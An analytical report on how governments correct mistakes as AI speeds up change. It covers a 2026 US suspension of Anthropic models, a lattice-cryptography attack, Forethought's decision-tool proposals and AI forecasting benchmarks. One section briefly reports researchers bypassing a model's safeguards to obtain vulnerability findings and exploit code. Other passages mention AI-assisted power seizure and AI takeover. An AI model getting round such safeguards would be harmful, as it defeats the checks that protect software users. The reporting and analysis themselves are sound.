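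Congress might have avoided some of the cost of Covid-19 relief by legislating more slowly. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money in a loan scheme for small businesses went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Congress may still have been right to hurry, since many people couldn't have waited months for help with the rent.

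### Eighteen days in June

The fastest response in the table came from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

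Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

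The government withdrew its order after eighteen days, which is impressively fast, but it isn't clear who had made the mistake. Anthropic tested other models, including several much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the government had taken a widely used product off the market for something people could easily do without it. Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion, however, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

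The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and the government had not made the order public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The Commerce Department had also acted without the interagency process it uses for export licences, which involves the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the law doesn't require an interagency process for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments might have asked whether weaker models could do the same thing, which would have been worth settling before the order went out.

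The government settled this case quickly but didn't turn it into a general rule. In July, Kessler said he expected more rules and pointed to a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. He added that companies now knew his bureau could limit a model's distribution if they didn't use the framework. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A developer preparing its next model still couldn't look up how serious a flaw had to be before the government would step in.

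### Two weeks to assess, nine years to replace

Anthropic's AI had found a new quantum attack on some problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, cryptographers had to judge whether the attack undermined the codes that governments were about to rely on. A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet today, so governments are moving to methods designed to resist one, and several of these methods use lattices.

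The attack turned out not to be a practical threat. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current US standards, it needs far more computation than attacks that were already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short. The group published its assessment on November 30, the same day as Anthropic's results, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. Some of the cryptographers had about two weeks to study the work, because Anthropic had shared it with them on November 16. They also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs.

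If the attack had worked, officials would have known within weeks but needed years to act. NIST asked for candidate methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. In June 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to them, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The switch requires finding every device and program that uses the old methods, and some hardware may need replacing.

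The table's figure of ninety years of technology may be too low for cryptography, which depends on mathematics, a field that has sped up more than most. Some of the damage is also impossible to undo. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a new cipher cannot protect the copies they already have.

Two days after Anthropic published its research, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who confirmed that the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's. He wouldn't name the algorithms.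 Secrecy is reasonable when publishing the details might help attackers, but it leaves a hospital or a bank unable to judge how urgently it needs to act.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends the same and warns that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to. Designing systems this way takes work in advance, but it shortens the response time, and nobody has to predict which method will fail.

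### Learning from the results

The last step in correcting a mistake is often the slowest. Britain entered its first Covid-19 lockdown in March 2020, and its public inquiry reported on the government's decisions in November 2025. At a compression factor of ten, more than 56 years of technological progress would have taken place between the lockdown and the report. In 2008, the US Congress rescued the banks in 18 days, but it did not pass its main reform of banking regulation until July 2010, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules.

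Part of the delay comes from how little legislators know about what they oversee. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalls that few British members of Parliament understood the derivatives behind the 2008 crash. Regulators and bank boards did little better, and nearly all the expertise was inside the troubled firms. He adds that legislators are still working out whether and how to regulate social media, some twenty years after Facebook opened to the public. His estimate that just one of the 650 members of the House of Commons may have the background to question AI companies properly is weaker evidence, because it came from ChatGPT.

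Institutions can learn much faster when people plan for it. In March 2020, British researchers started the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned patients in ordinary hospitals to different Covid-19 treatments. By mid-June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients, and British hospitals began using it straight away. The trial had a comparison group from the first day, whereas a public inquiry has to work out afterwards what happened and why.

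Few policies are that easy to test. Thousands of people had the same illness, and doctors knew within 28 days whether each patient had survived. A government can't randomly assign countries to different rules on autonomous weapons. Even where an experiment is possible, Popper's worry about too many things changing at once would apply, and the benefits of a school reform, for example, might still take ten years to show.

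### Who decides when there is no time

The quickest responses tend to leave the decision to a few officials. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that this follows from how liberal democracies divide power. Legislatures make general rules for the future, so they have time to deliberate. Courts judge what has already happened, while executives deal with the present and have to act quickly. When society speeds up, general rules go out of date sooner and more problems look like emergencies, so legislatures give the executive more discretion.

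In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that legislatures struggle to catch up because democratic decisions take time. People have to form opinions, organise and persuade each other, which gets slower as societies become more diverse and the questions more complicated. Meanwhile, technology and markets speed up. Rosa calls the growing gap desynchronisation, and it leaves politics mostly reacting to changes that began elsewhere. He also writes of a shrinking present, in which past experience stays a reliable guide for less and less time. Experienced legislators and judges would therefore lose part of their advantage.

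Scheuerman's account fits the June order closely, since the Commerce Department used a power it already had and Congress asked questions a month later. It fits the Covid-19 relief law less well, because Congress passed that itself. Executives aren't reliably fast, either. By mid-July, the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models within three days of their release had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, which S&P Global reported was the longest gap since 2008. Officials can act quickly on the one problem that has their attention, but their agency may not be able to keep up with ten times as many problems.

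A decision made without deliberation is more likely to rest on a factual mistake, because the people who would have spotted it never saw the draft. It also tends to come without public reasons, so courts and voters have less to check it against. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's first draft of the 2008 bank bailout would have given one official $700 billion with no judicial review, and Congress fixed some of that in two weeks of argument. Deliberation also matters for questions about goals, such as how to share great wealth, because the losing side is more likely to accept the result if it was heard.

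Deliberation doesn't guarantee a good result. The EU debated the AI Act for more than three years and still set deadlines it couldn't meet. But if governments act in haste and get used to handling most of the grand challenges by emergency order, they may make it easier for a small group to seize power.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government could try to avoid haste by acting early, but David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. The European Commission faced the first part of it when drafting the AI Act, because ChatGPT did not yet exist.

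Faster technological change could leave less time between a product's harms becoming visible and people becoming dependent on it. Suppose the harms take two years to show and dependence takes ten years to develop. A regulator then has eight years to act on the harms while the product is still easy to restrict, which is enough if it needs five years to respond. If both processes ran ten times as fast, it would have less than ten months.

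Some harms would still take as long to appear as they did before, such as a disease that develops slowly or an effect on how children learn. Suppose a harm takes two years to show, but people become dependent on the product after one. The regulator would then learn of the harm only after it was no longer easy to prevent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion, dependence would take much longer than that, and regulators would keep most of their eight years. Slow diffusion helps with products that millions of people have to adopt, but not with a weapon that one army can start using alone.

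Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem, and thought people should instead prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. Examples include replaceable cryptography and a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. This advice is harder to follow when countries are competing, because a rival may choose a more powerful option that can't be undone.

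Governments can also speed up their own procedures without any AI. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) recommends laws that set firm deadlines for agencies, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses one. Congress has done this for hazardous waste. A framework from Senator Mark Kelly would give agencies six months to publish safety standards for AI. If technology advanced ten times faster, those six months would bring five years of progress at today's pace. Governments could also slow AI development, as Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to do by banning recursive self-improvement.

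A default rule that takes effect automatically at a deadline puts pressure on a slow agency only if lawmakers are willing to let it take effect. The AI Act's high-risk obligations were due to start on August 2, 2026, whether or not the standards were ready, but legislators moved the date because they didn't want the obligations to start without the standards. Lawmakers are more likely to let a default rule take effect if companies can follow it from the first day, so someone has to work out its details before the deadline.

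## The proposal to speed up correction with AI

Working out a rule's details before a deadline takes a lot of reading, drafting and argument, and AI can already do some of that quickly. The proposal is to build tools that apply AI to every step of error correction, and to start before an intelligence explosion makes them urgent. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for this in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They suggest that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should make this a focus now.

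Some of the recommended tools target one danger, such as AI that does safety research or monitors for new epidemics. Others are more general, such as epistemic tools, which help people work out what is true and what is coming, and coordination tools, which help them reach and keep agreements. In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour general improvements in decision-making partly because these would also help with unforeseen challenges.

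### A tool for each step

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces 19 tools that current or near-future AI could power. Several correspond to steps in the cycle of error correction.

| Step | Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a policy fails | Structured transparency | Compare an agency's internal records with its public claims and report mismatches to an oversight body |
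| Finding out why | Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back through its citations to the original data |
| Agreeing on a change | Fast facilitation, automated negotiation | Find proposals that a large group, or several opposed parties, can accept |
| Making the change | Confidential monitoring | Check that each side is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets to the other |
| Watching the result | Reliability tracking | Compare what officials and experts predicted or promised with what happened |

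Faster detection of errors could limit harm like that done by Britain's Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because it relied on a faulty computer system called Horizon. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI with access to an institution's records could catch contradictions in cases like this as they emerge. Investigators would see only the suspicious parts, so most of the data could stay private. But the Post Office would have had to hand over accurate records, and an institution with something to hide might alter them first. The simplest version, in which existing inspectors use AI to read documents they can already obtain, avoids some of this difficulty and needs no new law.

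To help people reach agreement, Forethought imagines an AI facilitator that would hold short private conversations with three to 300 people. It would identify where they agree and disagree, draft a proposal, and revise it in response to complaints. In a negotiation, each side would have its own AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator would hear both sides' private information without passing it on. A government could then tell the mediator how much it would concede without weakening its position. But some parties would still gain by lying to the mediator, and Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet.

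Two further tools would work before anything has gone wrong. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. If someone asked how good British AI will be in two years, the service would turn that into several precise questions, look up similar past cases, search for other evidence and return probabilities. A scenario planner would simulate the consequences of a proposed policy hundreds of times, with AI playing the main actors and a "game master" judging what their choices lead to. The planner is harder to trust, because a bias in the game master would affect every run and nobody can check a scenario until the date it describes.

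Cost shouldn't prevent much of this. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimated that an AI note correcting a misleading social media post would cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Checking everything that one person reads might take three million tokens an hour and cost between one dollar and hundreds of dollars. Prices for a given level of performance have since fallen a lot. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people lying less once others can easily check what they say. Officials who expect to be caught have less reason to hide a failing policy, so correction could start sooner.

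The same tools could also do harm. Companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, and a small group could use it to plan a coup. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "trust lock-in", where people come to rely on a mediocre or biased tool that keeps recommending itself over better ones. This would be especially bad because people would be using the faulty tool to look for mistakes. Forethought adds that people and institutions have usually adapted to new forms of deception, but only at human speed. Premise 4 therefore applies to the tools as well, since a regulator that can't keep up with AI in general may not keep up with AI that gives advice.

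### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies will build profitable tools soon after they become possible. They think extra effort might bring the most profitable tools forward by a few weeks or months, and others by many months or even years. Fist, Burga and Hwang explain in *Preparing for Launch* why the market might be slow to build some tools. Some uses of AI create public goods, which companies tend to undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. A tool for checking compliance with a treaty probably belongs in this group, since it would benefit billions of people but have only a few governments as customers.

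Speeding up a defence by a few months could decide whether it arrives before the threat it is meant to stop. Suppose that AI able to help someone make a dangerous virus becomes widely available in June, and a good system for screening orders of genetic material would be ready in September. Speeding up the screening system by four months would make it ready in May. Without that, there would be a three-month gap, which at a compression factor of ten would contain two and a half years' worth of new technology. Nobody knows in advance whether a threat or its defence will come first, so some of the effort would go into tools that would have arrived in time anyway.

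Forethought suggests several ways to get a tool built and used sooner. Developers can collect the data it will need, such as a set of past decisions with their errors marked, or build tests that measure how well it works. They can also write scaffolding, the software that gives a model instructions and other programs to use. Supporters can persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for the tool, or they can remove practical obstacles to using it. Most of these steps require nobody's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to agree.

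Some of this work would lose its value quickly. As AI takes over software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong version of most tools, and scaffolding written in 2026 may be useless with the models of 2027. The main constraints would then be computing power, whether people trust the tool, and whether anyone can tell that it works well. Forecasts are fairly easy to judge because events eventually prove them right or wrong, but advice on a moral question is much harder. Training AI to give moral answers people like could make it more persuasive without improving its advice.

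The case for starting now is therefore strongest for work that has to happen at human speed. Recording how experienced officials make decisions and earning a court's trust both take months or years, however good the AI is. Starting this work early would probably help even if today's software proves useless.

### The case for leaving it to superintelligence

Some people believe that everything depends on alignment. If so, there is little reason to build treaty-checking software now, and people should work on alignment and leave the other problems to aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think leaving problems to later AI is right in some cases. For example, there isn't much point in paying people to search for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon search far faster.

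AI's help may come too late. In *Project ideas* (January 2024), Finnveden called the prospect of AI helping later one of the best arguments against working on such questions now. But he thought it unclear whether AI could analyse a problem before it could cause it. For example, a small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power in a country. The group would then also control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore a balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, because AI could take over more easily with powerful people helping it.

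The best chance to deal with other challenges comes before they arrive. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones their armies build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one had barely changed in almost 60 years. Even if a superintelligent adviser pointed out that a rule on asteroid mining was a mistake, the countries that had gained from it would still have to agree to change it.

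Preparation can also take years, whatever advice is available. Governments need time to negotiate a treaty or set up an agency, and officials need time to learn enough to judge what AI tells them. Elections also cause delays. Whoever wins the American presidency in November 2028 will normally hold office until January 2033, so voters may choose who governs during an intelligence explosion before they know there will be one.

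Agreements to share power are easiest before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. They argue that a country would rather be guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of controlling everything. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing, before either wins a race to superintelligence, that the winner will share the benefits, since the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

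This works even if both countries are somewhat overconfident. Suppose each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. If twice the resources were worth twice as much to them, each would demand at least a 70% share, and no agreement would be possible. But people usually care less about each further gain. If the value of resources rose with their square root, a 70% chance of everything would be worth the same as a guaranteed 49%, and both countries would accept an even split. The harder problem is making the winner keep its promise. Forethought hopes AI could help by verifying and perhaps even enforcing agreements, but it considers this technically difficult.

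Some researchers at Forethought argue for more waiting. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises people who study AI strategy to postpone most questions that won't matter until AI can help answer them, including how to divide up the resources of space. Its rough guess is that the world's capacity for such research will be a hundred times greater in about five years. One reader replied that if there is a 50% chance that AI will do vastly more work on a question in time, the expected value of working on it now falls by about half, and at 90% it falls to about a tenth. That would make the prospect of later help a reason to do less work on a question, but not to drop it. Another reader noted that the advice is about research, and that physical preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases, can't be sped up as easily.

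Leaving problems to superintelligence makes most sense if AI has little effect on the world until a sudden breakthrough, a path that Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls a silent intelligence explosion. There would be hardly any time to introduce decision tools before the breakthrough, so safety research would matter more. The present path hasn't been very silent, since AI is proving famous conjectures and governments are restricting its release. The last part could still be silent if companies keep their strongest systems to themselves.

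### Three times faster, and at most four

Decision tools could reduce the harm from mistakes by shortening each cycle of correction, letting correction start earlier, or making each attempt more likely to succeed. The effect of shortening the cycle is the easiest to calculate.

Suppose a government needs 24 months to correct a policy, with 18 months for analysis and drafting and six for consultation, voting and waiting for results. If AI made analysis and drafting ten times faster, they would take 1.8 months and the whole process would take 7.8 months, making it about three times as fast. Even if analysis and drafting took no time, the remaining six months would limit the speed-up to a factor of four.

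| Case | Analysis and drafting | Consultation, voting and results | Total | New technology per cycle at a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 18 months | 6 months | 24 months | 20 years' worth |
| First part ten times faster | 1.8 months | 6 months | 7.8 months | 6.5 years' worth |
| First part instant | None | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years' worth |
| First part ten times faster, second part twice as fast | 1.8 months | 3 months | 4.8 months | 4 years' worth |

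At a compression factor of ten, the government would need a cycle of 2.4 months to keep up as well as it does now. If AI-assisted analysis and drafting took 1.8 of those months, about 18 days would remain for consultation, voting and waiting for results.

AI tools could shorten some of the second part, since an AI facilitator can interview thousands of people at once. But people might not accept a consultation that lasted only a weekend, and a change to how schools teach reading would take as long as ever to show results. The tenfold gain in the first part may also be too optimistic. If officials spend three of the original 18 months reading and judging other people's work, and AI speeds up only the other 15, both parts together take 10.5 months, which is 2.3 times as fast as before. Programmers already have this problem, because AI has greatly increased the amount of code they produce but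 not the amount of software they finish.

Making fewer mistakes could help as much as moving faster. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of fixing the problem, so a government needs two attempts on average. Two attempts take 48 months without tools and 15.6 months with the 7.8-month cycle. If better analysis also raised the chance of success to 75%, the average would fall to 10.4 months, 4.6 times as fast as the original process. This assumes the problem stays the same between attempts, but at a compression factor of ten it may not. A policy that would have worked in January could be out of date by October.

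None of these changes reaches a factor of ten on its own, but governments could also reduce the compression factor. A government that corrected mistakes three times as fast could cope with technology advancing three times as fast about as well as it copes now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down, and that required safety tests would slow everyone if enough countries adopted them. Their stranger suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. Developers would use up some of the possible software improvements early, leaving less room for a sudden jump later. That might lower the peak speed, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

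### Starting before the problem arrives

In the 24-month example, suppose a government spends two of the six months in the second part waiting for results. That wait can't begin until the new technology is in use, but the government could do everything else beforehand. If it had a rule ready on the first day, it would know two months later whether the rule worked, which is within the 2.4 months it has at a factor of ten.

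Without tools, the government would need 22 months' warning to do this. With analysis and drafting sped up tenfold, it would need a little under six. At a compression factor of ten, the government would then have to forecast about five years' worth of technology instead of about eighteen, which is much easier. Faster analysis therefore makes a short warning useful, and even a modest improvement in forecasting might help more than the limit of four suggests.

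Governments can also agree on rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose limits on claiming resources in space that would begin once an intelligence explosion was under way, or once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Legislators could consult and vote at their normal speed, years before the rule applied. Such agreements may also be easier to reach, because few people yet know what they would lose under the rule.

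Everyone has to be able to tell when the condition has been met, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of an intelligence explosion when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. This kind of judgement can be hard. METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and a company that didn't want a rule to apply could have used that uncertainty to argue for months.

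More public information would make these disputes easier to settle. Cotra, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, argues that AI companies may need to publish evidence of how fast their research is speeding up, because small government agencies alone can't interpret it quickly enough or create the shared understanding that makes a warning believable. Even if legislators believe a warning, they need to know what is coming in enough detail to write a rule for it. A forecast that AI will soon make new weapons possible is a good reason to hire experts, but legislators can't use it to decide which materials to control.

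## What AI forecasting can and cannot warn of

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast many events about as well as the best human forecasters, within minutes and for a few dollars. Nearly all of those events were weeks or months away, and anyone could check the outcome. In an intelligence explosion, institutions would need warnings about rarer and stranger events, such as a new kind of weapon or an attempt to seize power. Good scores on ordinary questions are only weak evidence that AI can give such warnings.

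### From a question to a probability

In mid-2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a forecasting system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. As he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the system took five minutes, cost him $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5% to 10%.

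Systems like these add search tools and detailed instructions to an ordinary language model. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one that worked fairly well. The system goes through five steps.

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and searches the news for each. For an election, these might cover campaign money and the state of the economy as well as the polls.
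2. A cheaper model rates each article from its title and first 250 words, throws out the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest.
3. A stronger model reads the 15 most relevant summaries, argues for and against the event, and settles on a first probability. It then considers how often similar things have happened before and whether it is being overconfident.
4. The system repeats the reasoning to get six estimates. Three come from a model with extra training on earlier forecasts that had beaten a human crowd.
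5. It combines the six into a trimmed mean, an average that plays down the most extreme estimates.

A developer can also adjust a system's final probabilities. If events the system gives an 80% chance happen 90% of the time, the developer can raise its future 80% forecasts to 90%. Halawi and colleagues found that news made the largest difference, and that standard corrections of this kind didn't help because the combined forecasts were already close to how often the events happened.

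### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If a third of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 33% chance is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

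(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe.

Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast three events.

| Event | Did it happen? | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
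|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator approves a drug by June | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A ceasefire collapses | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Parliament passes a bill | No | 20% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.073 | | 0.215 |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions, but his average is almost three times as bad because he was confidently wrong about the bill. Three questions are far too few to show whether either of them is calibrated.

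### How AI caught up

Halawi and colleagues tested 14 language models without giving them any news. Most did no better than answering 50% every time, and the best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208 (lower is better). The full system, which could search for news, scored 0.179 on 914 questions from five forecasting sites, while the sites' human crowds scored 0.149. Averaging the two, with four times as much weight on the crowd, gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

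Later in 2024, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced *ForecastBench*, a test that releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks about events that haven't happened yet. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. "Dataset questions" come from templates applied to public data, such as whether a share price will rise or whether Niger will have more protests next month. For the first comparison, members of the public and superforecasters, people with consistently excellent records in forecasting contests, answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat every model. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives their score as 0.096 and the public's as about 0.121, where lower is better, and the best models did roughly as well as the public.

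The gap then shrank quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081, and projected a tie for late 2026. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, now adjusts scores for question difficulty, so these numbers aren't comparable with the first ones. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

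In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for AI. A statistical tie means only that the data can't rule out equal skill, and the institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

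Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly to the comparison. The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. The AI systems also answered different questions, up to two years later. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses in the comparison.

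For each market question, ForecastBench shows participants a market price from ten days before forecasts are due, which they can copy. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had copied this price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing that they could beat it. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, Cassi's system scored 76.6, the superforecasters 75.6 and the copied price about 71.

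The institute also runs basic models with and without the betting-market price. They typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. These models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the comparison is a harsh test of AI forecasting. Still, a legislature that asks about a technology nobody is betting on won't have a price to give the model.

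### The contests on Metaculus

In a more direct contest, the forecasting site Metaculus gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI systems, which it calls bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which both sides answered 99 questions. The professionals had three days to discuss and answer each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions.

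The team score compares how much probability each side gave to what happened. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. The seasonal scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's score | Probability the bots gave to what happened | Clear win for the professionals? |
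|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | About 11% less | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | About 9% less | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | About 16% less | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | About 18% less | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | About 1% less | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About 0.3% less | No |

Two equally good teams would usually differ by more than the summer gap. Individual professionals still had a slight edge. Four of them beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining all 274 bots didn't make a better team. They scored −12.08 together, presumably because the weak bots lowered the combined score.

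Other contests in 2026 were about as close. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in late August bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. He compares such results to exhibition matches. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the best AI did as well as the betting odds across 104 football matches. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, partly because it relied on market prices.

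AI had therefore roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by late 2026, but it hadn't clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because these events depend so much on chance. If they are right, AI will make expert-level forecasts cheap enough for any office to use, but the forecasts won't be much better than those a government could already buy. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, couldn't find a decisive objection and expects the next two years to settle the question.

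### Rare events and long horizons

These contests mostly measure skill at short-range questions. In Halawi and colleagues' data, the average question had 42 days to run. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but nobody can score a ten-year forecast from 2024 until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mainly short-range ones with plenty of data. Many of the questions would also be of little use to a government, such as those about chess ratings and podcast rankings mentioned in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system.

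The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities, which makes it a poor test of forecasts about rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of an engineered pandemic this year is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second has understated the danger tenfold, which could easily change how much a government spends on vaccines. But their expected scores differ by only 0.00008, about 1/200 of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI in early 2026. Telling the two forecasters apart with any confidence would take roughly 2,000 separate questions of this kind, and no government will ever have that many about engineered pandemics.

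Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works well as long as the world keeps behaving as it did. Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on things staying as they are, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions in 2026, but during an intelligence explosion it would lead a bot to dismiss the events that governments most needed to hear about. FutureSearch qualified its 7% forecast for the common cold in a similar way, describing the goal as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration".

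People have trouble with this too, as the surprise over the Riemann hypothesis showed. Alexander notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for higher numbers, and decided the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may be right, but he admits it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenge his views.

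### Testing on the past

Researchers could avoid waiting ten years for results by testing a system on past events, which they call backtesting. They might give a model only news from before 2019 and ask it about a pandemic. But it is hard to keep the model from drawing on later events in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways that answers can leak into such tests.

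The choice of questions in a forecasting test can reveal the answers. One question in Halawi and colleagues' data asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If a researcher can already score that question in 2024, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that data had settled early in this way.

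Search engines leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Some models' training data also includes events after their stated cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore later information doesn't reliably work because the model can't identify when it learned something.

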